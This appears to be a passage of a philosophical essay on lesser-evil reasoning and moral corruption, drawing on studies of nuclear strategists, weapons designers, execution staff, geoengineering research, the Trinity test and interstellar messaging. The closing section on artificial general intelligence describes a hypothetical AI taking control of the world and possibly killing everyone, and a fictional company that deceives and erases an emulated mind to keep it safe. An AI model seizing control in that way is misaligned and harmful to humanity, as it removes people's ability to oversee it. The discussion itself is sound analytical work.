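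Her account has strengths as evidence for the change reading. It describes one person before and after, and because she arrived as a critic, a taste for the weapons can't explain her later fearlessness. She also doesn't say that she had learned anything that made war less likely. But she relied on her memory of what she used to feel, and she was already looking for an effect of language. She interviewed students at the beginning, middle and end of their training, but doesn't say whether they were the same students and gives no figures for what they told her. Some loss of fear is also normal in any grim occupation and needn't be a moral failing. Medical students, for example, get used to corpses without being thought worse people.

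At the end of the year, Cohn still thought American nuclear policy was badly misguided. Her attention had shifted much further than her considered opinions, and she was able to notice the shift and write about it. Others may not have been able to notice it in themselves. Newcomers told her that the cold discussions soon became normal and that they came to think the language wasn't the problem.

Her paper is still widely discussed. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies international conflict, returned to it in a series on influential ideas from the institute's past. That is a sign of the paper's influence, but it doesn't replicate her findings. Replicating them would mean asking newcomers to the field about their fears before they learn the vocabulary and again a year later.

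### Weapons designers at Livermore

In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had once protested against nuclear weapons, studied the people who designed them at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. He had no security clearance, and in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post he says the cafeteria was the only part of the laboratory he was allowed to enter. The study therefore rests on interviews, not on watching people at work, as Yee (1998) points out in a review of the book.

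Gusterson's interviews suggest that the people who apply for such jobs are not all callous. MIT News reports that three-quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians and that their politics varied, with an unexpected number of liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Some suffered a good deal when churches strongly criticized the laboratory in the 1980s. But the scientists did not fear the weapons they made, and they generally considered the work ethical because they believed the weapons prevented war.

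Gusterson gives secrecy as part of the explanation. Scientists could not discuss their work with outsiders, so they seldom heard an informed objection from anyone they trusted. According to MIT Technology Review, one wife learned what her husband was working on only because she sat in on his interview for the book.

Nuclear tests also played a part. A young scientist who helped to run one had to overcome huge technical obstacles, and success brought him into the community. It also strengthened his colleagues' shared belief that competent people can keep atomic weapons under control, and this confidence carried over to nuclear deterrence as a whole. Someone who has seen a dozen devices behave as predicted has good reason to trust the calculations, but he has learned nothing about how two frightened governments would behave in a crisis, which is where deterrence would fail. So the same experience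 could lead to both justified and unjustified changes of belief, and the scientist might not notice the difference.

Gusterson believed the laboratory changed people. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, he writes that it moulds "their fears, their joys, and their excitements" and turns them to the service of deterrence. But a few pages later in the book, Donald King, an administrator who had left to join the antinuclear movement, offers a different explanation. He thought that most employees had come, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good, and that they had never thought much about whether the work was moral. If King is right, many recruits arrived at Livermore without a view on nuclear weapons and adopted the prevailing one, rather than abandoning earlier moral objections.

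The interviews cannot show which of these two accounts is right, because Gusterson met the scientists when they were already weapons designers. A fifty-year-old's memory of his beliefs at twenty-five is poor evidence of what he believed then. People with strong objections had probably never applied, or had left, as King did.

### Prison staff who carry out executions

Psychologists have gone further in studying prison staff who carry out executions in the American South. These staff repeatedly do something grave that they believe is justified, so they are useful for testing how people get used to such acts, even though executions are not a catastrophic risk.

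The research draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. He held that people normally avoid acting against their standards because they would condemn themselves if they did, but that they can keep those standards and stop applying them to a particular activity. Bandura lists eight ways of doing so in *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*. A person may appeal to a worthy end, use euphemisms, or compare what he does with something worse. He may pass the responsibility to his superiors or spread it across a group. He may also play down the victims' suffering, think of them as less than human, or blame them for it.

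In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo looked for these eight mechanisms among prison staff in three states. They interviewed nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff*. The staff fell into three groups: execution teams, support teams who comforted the families of the victims and of the condemned, and guards with no part in executions. The execution teams offered the most justifications, denied personal responsibility most strongly and dehumanised the prisoners most. The support teams rejected such thinking, as did the uninvolved guards, though somewhat less firmly.

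This could mean that carrying out executions makes people disengage, or that people who disengage easily end up on execution teams. In an earlier round of fifty interviews, reported in Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*, Osofsky found that most of those working on death row did so by choice. In ABA Journal's *Executioner was convinced he would be condemned to hell*, a South Carolina official who picked executioners until 1998 recalls that he refused volunteers because he didn't want that sort of person working for him. His teams would have differed from those at a prison that welcomed volunteers even before their first execution.

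Another result Bandura reports looks more like change. Support staff, who listen to victims' relatives describe brutal murders, moved from rejecting moral disengagement to practising it as they took part in more executions. But if the researchers compared people with different amounts of experience, as seems likely, the same pattern could appear because some people left. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of twenty recruits score 2 on a five-point scale of disengagement and the other ten score 4, for an average of 3. If six of the low scorers find the work unbearable and transfer, the average among those who remain is about 3.4, even though nobody's attitude has changed.

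Individual testimony is harder to explain away. One member of an execution team said that the first execution had really affected him and the next two or three had not. He added, "It affected me that it didn't affect me." He was troubled by the change, which suggests that his standards were intact even though his feelings had faded. Others said they avoided getting to know the prisoners, and one said he switched his working self off when he went home. At San Quentin, a guard who had strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners in 126 executions said that he was not the executioner.

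For some people, none of this works. The ABA Journal article describes an executioner named Baxley, a churchgoing Baptist who became convinced that killing for the state had condemned him to hell. He stopped going to services and began to think about suicide. A newspaper that interviewed him and nine others found that those who gave the injection or pressed the button had suffered most. *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, which re-examines three earlier publications on executioners, concludes that the procedures meant to protect staff from stress only partly work, and that the ways staff cope are not fixed.

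So the same work leaves some people numb and others tormented, which counts against any prediction that it changes everyone in the same direction. It is also unclear which outcome counts as corruption. On Walzer's view, Baxley's guilt would be to his credit, and the colleague who feels less each time would be the worrying case.

### Does the scale measure corruption?

Applying these results to lesser evils raises another difficulty. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of university teaching notes on the evidence, reproduces items from a questionnaire that Bandura and his colleagues gave to schoolchildren in 1996. To measure the habit of comparing one's conduct with something worse, the researchers asked whether insulting a classmate was acceptable because beating him would be worse. Children who agreed with such statements behaved more aggressively and felt less guilt.

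The statement about the classmate is a bad lesser-evil argument, because the child could do neither. But the chemist's argument for sulphate and the vaccination minister's argument have the same form. Someone who believes a sound lesser-evil argument would score as more disengaged just for believing it, and higher still for thinking that the end justifies the means. A critic therefore cannot use the total score to show that a justified choice has corrupted the person who made it.

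The separate mechanisms are more informative. To defend sulphate injection as the lesser evil, the chemist has to believe that something else is worse, but she doesn't have to think that the farmers who lose their rain are lesser beings, or that drought does them little harm. She has to count that harm properly to know whether her argument holds, so minimising it would be a mistake by the argument's own standards. The execution teams scored highest on dehumanisation as well as on justification, so the finding about them does not depend only on the doubtful items.

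A study of Americans before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 has the same problem. McAlister, Bandura and Owen found more moral disengagement after the attacks, along with more support for military force. The respondents had not chosen to join anything, so self-selection is not a concern. But an attack that kills thousands also gives people a reason to think force is justified, and it was hard to tell from the questionnaire whether a citizen had stopped caring about foreign civilians or had weighed a new danger.

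### Thinking about forbidden choices

Williams had suggested that merely thinking about terrible options might make them easier to accept. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people respond to someone who considers trading something sacred for money. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a large sum on saving a child's life or on other hospital needs. They disapproved of him more if he thought about it for a long time, even when he decided to save the child. When he instead had to choose between two children who needed the same treatment, they thought better of him for taking his time.

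The researchers also found what they called moral cleansing. People who had read about a forbidden trade-off became more willing to do something good, such as volunteering to promote organ donation. Their first response was to reaffirm their values, the reverse of what Williams feared. But they had read about the trade-off only once, in a story about somebody else. A planner who works with such trade-offs every day for ten years may respond quite differently, as Cohn seems to have done during her year among the strategists.

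The contrast between the two stories also helps explain why people disagree so sharply about geoengineering. To people who see it as a choice between the victims of drought and the victims of warming, it resembles the choice between two children, and long thought seems admirable. Kiehl and Gardiner saw it instead as a way to avoid the expense of emissions cuts, which resembles weighing a child's life against a sum of money. Tetlock's participants were judging another person, however, so their disgust is not evidence that thinking had damaged the administrator.

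### Small steps

Arendt thought that officials accept great evils because each measure is only slightly worse than the last. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested a similar idea in four laboratory studies, reported in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Participants had to catch other people cheating. They were less likely to object when the cheating grew a little at a time than when it jumped to the same level all at once, partly because they didn't notice the gradual change.

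Since the researchers controlled how fast the cheating grew, selection cannot explain the difference. But unlike a career, the sessions were short and little was at stake. The participants were also checking other people's conduct, whereas the official Arendt describes has to judge his own as well. The experiments are good evidence that people overlook slow decline, but they provide very little evidence that people's values decline with it.

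Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s are often cited on the same point. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* reports that volunteers believed they were giving a man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. In the basic version, everyone went to at least 300 volts, and 65 per cent went to the end. But that version had no comparison group starting at a high voltage, so it cannot show that the small steps caused people to continue.

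The same paper argues that people continue when they identify with the person in authority and believe he is right, which challenges the usual lesson that they obey blindly. If so, sincere belief in the lesser evil would in one respect be more dangerous than mere obedience. A scientist who thinks she is saving the planet has a stronger reason to carry on past the point where she should have stopped than Milgram's volunteers, who thought they were helping science.

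### What happens when people hear about geoengineering

Experiments on solar geoengineering have mostly tested Gardiner's worry that the prospect of a technical remedy will weaken people's will to cut emissions. In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) gave 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England the same scientific information about climate change, but varied what they read beforehand. Those who first read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group. They were also less divided along cultural lines over whether the science was valid.

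Kahan's explanation is that people resist evidence when it seems to threaten their way of life. Someone who distrusts regulation may dismiss climate science if he thinks the only remedy is more regulation, and take it more seriously once he hears of a remedy that relies on human ingenuity. This change of belief is arguably an improvement, but the reason for it is poor, because the existence of a remedy he likes is no evidence that the planet is warming.

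A person may worry about the climate but be unwilling to pay anything to protect it. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) gave more than 650 people in Germany the opportunity to pay to offset carbon emissions. Participants whom the researchers had told about sulphate injection bought more offsets, apparently because they saw the technology as a threat.

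Both experiments assigned people to groups at random, so they are better evidence of cause than any of the fieldwork. They count against the simple claim that hearing about geoengineering makes the public complacent, but they don't rule out complacency in governments or oil companies, where Gardiner mostly expected it. They also measured people's reactions to a first encounter with the idea. If fear of the injections made the Germans more generous, the effect may fade as the idea becomes familiar, much as Cohn's fear of nuclear war did.

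### The people who work on it

Much less is known about the researchers. Astrid Dannenberg and Sonja Zitzelsberger surveyed climate scientists and people involved in international climate negotiations for *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts* (2019). Experts who expected severe global damage from climate change tended to be more opposed to geoengineering, while those who expected severe damage in their own country tended to be more in favour of it.

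The first finding fits poorly with the charge in Breakthrough Journal that advocates come to believe in catastrophe to justify the technology. If that happened often, one might expect the most pessimistic experts to support the technology most strongly. But most of the experts surveyed did not work on geoengineering, and each was surveyed only once. The survey can show which beliefs go together, but not which came first or how ten years in a sulphate programme would affect them.

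A study that followed researchers through such a programme would be slow but not especially difficult. Applicants who turned the job down would make a good comparison group. The investigators would also have to keep in touch with people who left, as Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. If the study lost track of those who left over moral objections, the remaining researchers would appear to have hardened as a group even if nobody's attitudes had changed.

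The questions would need to distinguish a change in moral attitudes from a change in the evidence. Asking a chemist how worried she is about drought would not do this, because if she is less worried after ten years, she may have stopped caring about the farmers, or the models may have improved. It would be better to give her the same imaginary forecast each time, for example that the injections would double the risk of ruin in one valley, and ask whether she would still go ahead and what she would do for the people there. New evidence about the real valley should not affect her answer. If she became more willing to go ahead over the years, and her counterparts outside the programme did not, the change would need an explanation other than new evidence about the climate.

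## Technologies with no precedent on a planetary scale

Forecasting that sulphate injections will ruin farmers in one valley requires evidence of what sulphate does, and much of that evidence comes from volcanoes. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, it put nearly 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, according to the US Geological Survey. NASA's *Global Effects of Mount Pinatubo* (2001) gives about 15 million. Sulphur makes up half the weight of the gas, so the eruption released roughly 7.5 to 10 million tons of sulphur. Winds spread the haze around the world over the next two years. EBSCO's *Mount Pinatubo eruption and its effect on global climate* puts the temporary cooling of the Earth's surface at about 0.5 °C.

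The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo is a planetary-scale precedent, meaning an earlier event or human act of comparable reach that people can use to judge a new technology. It provides useful evidence of physical effects but no moral guidance about causing them, because nobody chose the eruption. People could be judged only on how they responded to it, and the forecasters did well. The USGS credits Philippine and American scientists with saving at least 5,000 lives. A farmer whose crops failed because of the volcano's haze would have had bad luck, but if aerosol injections had the same effect, he could complain to whoever ordered them.

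People look to earlier human acts for moral context. When Preston suggests that geoengineering might make amends, he assumes that the emissions were a wrong on a planetary scale, which the injections could help to repair. Gardiner assumes the same wrong when he charges that we would be avoiding cleaning up after ourselves. Neither philosopher distinguishes precedents that give evidence from precedents that give moral context, so any conclusions drawn from that distinction are inferences from their arguments, not claims of theirs.

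### The limits of a volcano as evidence

Gardiner cautions that decades of injections would amount to one continuous eruption. The difference from a single eruption matters most for the danger of stopping. Pinatubo's haze dispersed and its cooling ended without a disastrous burst of warming, but the haze had been offsetting the warming from only a couple of years' worth of added carbon dioxide. After fifty years of injections, the haze would be offsetting the warming from fifty years' worth, so Pinatubo doesn't show that stopping a long programme would be safe.

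Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, treats a sudden stop as perhaps the largest risk of the technology. Responsible managers would have every reason to continue the injections, so he worries mainly about a war or a pandemic that prevents them from doing so. The survivors would then face rapid warming on top of the first disaster. Baum calls this a double catastrophe and thinks it could even cause human extinction. He cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year, and infers that a war is virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. Over 500 years, this is true at the higher rate, which gives a chance of more than 99 per cent, but the lower rate gives only about 39 per cent. Even that is alarming if a war would also bring rapid warming.

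Baum finds it quite plausible that civilisation could survive the worst of ordinary warming but would collapse if the injections stopped suddenly. If so, people should refuse the injections, however painful the warming became. Step 6 of the Arm the Future argument, that geoengineering is less bad than catastrophe, would then be false. Baum does not claim to know that it is. In 2014 he thought both options were too uncertain for anyone to give a good answer.

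His uncertainty about the other option matters because severe warming has no close precedent either. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, through two cycles of ice ages and warm periods. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, and civilisation has developed in the unusually stable climate since. Baum warns that temperatures could now rise well beyond anything our species has known. When the air is hot and humid enough, people cannot cool themselves by sweating, and they die unless they find air conditioning. In some scenarios, such conditions would sometimes occur over much of the world's land.

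So a critic who rejects the injections as an untried experiment may be accepting another one. Lack of precedent counts against an option only to the extent that people understand the alternative better.

### Acting without evidence

If the world had never had a large volcanic eruption, an official deciding about sulphate would have only theory to go on. She would have less reason to call it the lesser evil, because she would know less about how bad it was. A critic would also be more justified in calling her reckless, because careful study is a large part of her defence against that charge, and she would have much less to study.

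But Gardiner's main reason for thinking that even a justified choice could mar her life, the harm to innocent people, would be harder to apply if she lacked good models, because she would not be ordering the injections knowing that a particular valley will probably lose its rain. This ignorance helps her only if she honestly doesn't know whether there will be any victims at all. If she is sure that the injections will ruin somebody, it doesn't help that she can't say whom.

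If the young atmospheric chemist improves the rainfall models, the official's eventual decision will be less reckless, but the official will also know more precisely whom she will harm. If foreseen harm mars a life, an official who cared about her own moral record would have a reason to cancel the rainfall studies, which would obviously be worse than reading them. A defender of the verdict reading can sensibly reply that avoidable ignorance also counts against a person, but must then accept that knowing about the victims does not make the official worse than a colleague who took care not to find out.

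### Acting without an earlier wrong

The clearest case with no moral precedent is a naturally warming world, which Preston says "completely eliminates" Gardiner's primary concerns about moral corruption. But people in that world also have nothing to make amends for, so neither the charge of moral corruption nor the reply to it applies.

The official in that world can still defend herself as a rescuer. Preston observes that people help those dying of natural infections or drowning in annual floods, though they caused neither. Her defence is simpler than an emitter's, but it does not justify as much. A country making amends ought to make large sacrifices, because it owes them. A rescuer who did nothing wrong may owe less to the people she rescues, but she still owes something to the farmers whose rain she takes, because she is the one taking it. The same is true of the president of the small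 island state, who did not cause the warming either.

### The first nuclear test

Baum's great downside dilemma is a choice whether to take a risk that will greatly improve human life if it goes well, and may end civilisation if it does not. He compares it to Russian roulette. Most comfortable people would refuse to play for a million dollars, but someone who was sick and penniless might reasonably accept. A great downside dilemma need not be a genuine moral dilemma, because one of the options may be right. A lesser-evil argument applies when refusing the risk would also be very bad.

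One of his historical cases is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. The American government believed the bomb could make Japan surrender without a long and bloody invasion. But some physicists had worried the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. If the air became hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the world.

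A hot region of air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and the reaction can spread only if the gains are larger. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues on the bomb project calculated that the losses would always be larger. Their 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that the bombs then being considered could not produce the temperatures in question. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, this analysis refuted the possibility "fairly definitively". But the physicists left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment.

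Baum takes that recommendation as a sign that the risk gave them some pause before the test. This is doubtful because the report dates from 1946, when they had already seen three bombs explode. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, places Konopinski's demonstration before the test.

According to the same history, Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate and an associate director of the laboratory, jokingly took bets a few hours beforehand on whether the bomb would destroy the world. The joke is weak evidence of recklessness, because a colleague had already ruled out that possibility and people joke for many reasons, including nerves.

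The timetable is better evidence. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had ordered the test for 16 July because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. A storm threatened the firing time of four in the morning. Waiting for it to pass would make the test much safer, but more local people would be awake to notice a secret operation. Groves waited, and the bomb went off at half past five. So he was willing to delay an hour or two for safety, but political pressure made a longer delay very unlikely. The sign reading depends on details of this kind, about what people would and would not give up to reduce a risk.

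### Three chances in a million

Arthur Compton, who later had the Chicago scientists polled about using the bomb, reportedly considered Nazi rule a lesser evil than the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Inside Science quotes a remark attributed to him, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The remark is a lesser-evil argument against building the weapon.

In an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, however, Compton reportedly said he would not go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since the first seems to rule out any chance and the second accepts a small one. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three chances in a million come to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That may seem acceptable for ending a world war, but it leaves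 out everyone who would have been born later, and Baum thinks those people matter enormously.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reasonably doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. If the physicists' analysis was right, the atmosphere could not ignite, so a small probability could come only from the chance that they had made a mistake. Suppose Compton thought there was one chance in 10,000 that they had overlooked something important, and one in 100 that the air would ignite if they had. The risk would then be one in a million, and he could go ahead. If he raised the first guess to one in 1,000, the risk would be ten in a million, and he would have to stop. He could not have tested by experiment which guess was better. When a technology has no precedent, a ranking of evils may depend on guesses like these, even if the final number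 looks exact.

According to Baum, there have been more than two thousand further nuclear tests, the largest about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, and the atmosphere has never ignited. The ignition risk harmed nobody, so if helping to build the bomb marred any physicist's life, Hiroshima is a much better reason for thinking so. People can still do wrong without harming anyone, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, give the example of taking undue moral risks that happen to turn out well. Physicists who had gone ahead without calculating the ignition risk would have done wrong in this way, but the tarnishing objection is about people who took a risk that was worth taking, so the example doesn't cover them. It is hard to see how taking a justified risk that harms nobody could tarnish a person's life.

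### Messages to extraterrestrials

In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message about human beings and astronomy towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Any reply would reach Earth about 50,000 years after the message was sent. Some people expect contact to bring scientific knowledge, while others expect it to bring slavery or death. When Baum wrote in 2014, nobody knew whether sending such messages was safe.

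Baum counts the decision to send the 1974 message as a great downside dilemma, but it is a poor example of a lesser evil. He notes that 1974 was a fairly calm year, and the astronomers were not trying to prevent anything worse. The tarnishing objection therefore does not apply, because it grants that the choice was the best of a bad set. The astronomers could still be accused of ordinary recklessness, and in one way more easily than the scientists at Trinity, because they had no war to end. They also had no particular victims in mind and no earlier wrong to repair or hide.

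The case also shows that the timing of evidence matters. The physicists at Trinity learned within seconds whether they had been right about the atmosphere, and everyone who tested a bomb afterwards could rely on the result. The Arecibo astronomers will have been dead for nearly 50,000 years before any reply can reach Earth, so a reply could not reveal a mistake in time to stop people sending more messages.

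Past human acts can sometimes provide evidence about risk as well as moral context. Baum contributed to a risk analysis of the Lone Signal project, which sent messages to closer stars in 2013, and he discloses that the project funded his work. The analysis found no significant risk because the messages were no stronger than the radio and television signals that already leak into space. This resembles Preston's remark that the moral damage has already been done, but it is a better argument, because a faint message may add very little to the chance that somebody finds us, whereas a second wrong does add to the first. The comparison doesn't show that the leaking signals are safe, and it doesn't support sending more powerful messages. Baum reports a controversial argument that nobody should send those until people understand the risks better.

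### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence would be a computer system that can reason across a wide range of subjects, as people can. Baum describes the view that such a system might make itself vastly more intelligent and take control of the world. It might then solve many of humanity's problems, or kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing a badly chosen goal. He raises the lesser-evil argument as a question: what if the system has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else?

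On those numbers, launching the system is the lesser evil. If the second figure were 45 per cent, launching would be the greater evil, and people have even less to base these figures on than Compton had. There is no equivalent of Pinatubo. Bradley and Saad's story about a future company includes some of the analogies people use. A few worried people in it point out that humans threatened the survival of less capable hominid species, while others are reassured because technology has generally been good for humanity. Neither comparison is much help in predicting how a particular machine would behave.

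In Baum's scenario, global warming, poverty and the threat of war make the risk attractive, so there may be earlier wrongs to repair. A launch could then be an attempt to make amends, or a way to avoid dealing with those problems directly. Baum suggests keeping humanity out of such desperate circumstances, for instance by cutting emissions and helping the poor, so that fewer people are tempted to take the risk.

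Bradley and Saad quote public statements by three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The quoted passages promise great benefits, and Google DeepMind's also mentions extreme risks, but none argues that building the technology is a lesser evil. Bradley and Saad consider that argument as a possible defense for their imaginary company, OpenMind, which has built Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain who is very probably conscious. To make sure Emma is safe, OpenMind deceives her, erases her memories and destroys many copies of her. It could say that if it slowed down to treat her well, less ethical rivals would win the race and treat such minds much worse.

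Bradley and Saad reply that this defence has a "perversely self-fulfilling character". If every company accepts it, they all speed up the race that each cites as its justification. Invented figures for OpenMind's estimate of the harm done to digital minds show how this works.

| | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMind takes care | 10 | 100 |
| OpenMind rushes | 60 | 70 |

If OpenMind expects its rival to rush, rushing is the lesser evil, at 70 units of harm instead of 100. Suppose the rival also considers itself the more ethical company and makes the same estimates with the names reversed. Both then rush, and each chooses the lesser evil given what the other is doing. If both had taken care, the harm would have been 10.

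George's case was different, because the other chemist would have been zealous whatever George did. A small company that nobody watches may be in George's position, but the leading company is not, since its rivals are racing largely against it. Bradley and Saad hold that the front runner has a special burden to avoid contributing to such a race, though they allow that the circularity may not decisively refute the argument. But a front runner that cites its rivals without having tried to reach an agreement with them is much like a rich country that calls emissions cuts infeasible because it does not want to pay for them.

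Their objection concerns the wrong done to Emma, not how doing it affects people's character. But in the story, employees who raise ethical concerns about creating minds like Emma's tend to leave OpenMind quietly. As at Los Alamos, then, a less troubled staff would not show that anyone had changed.
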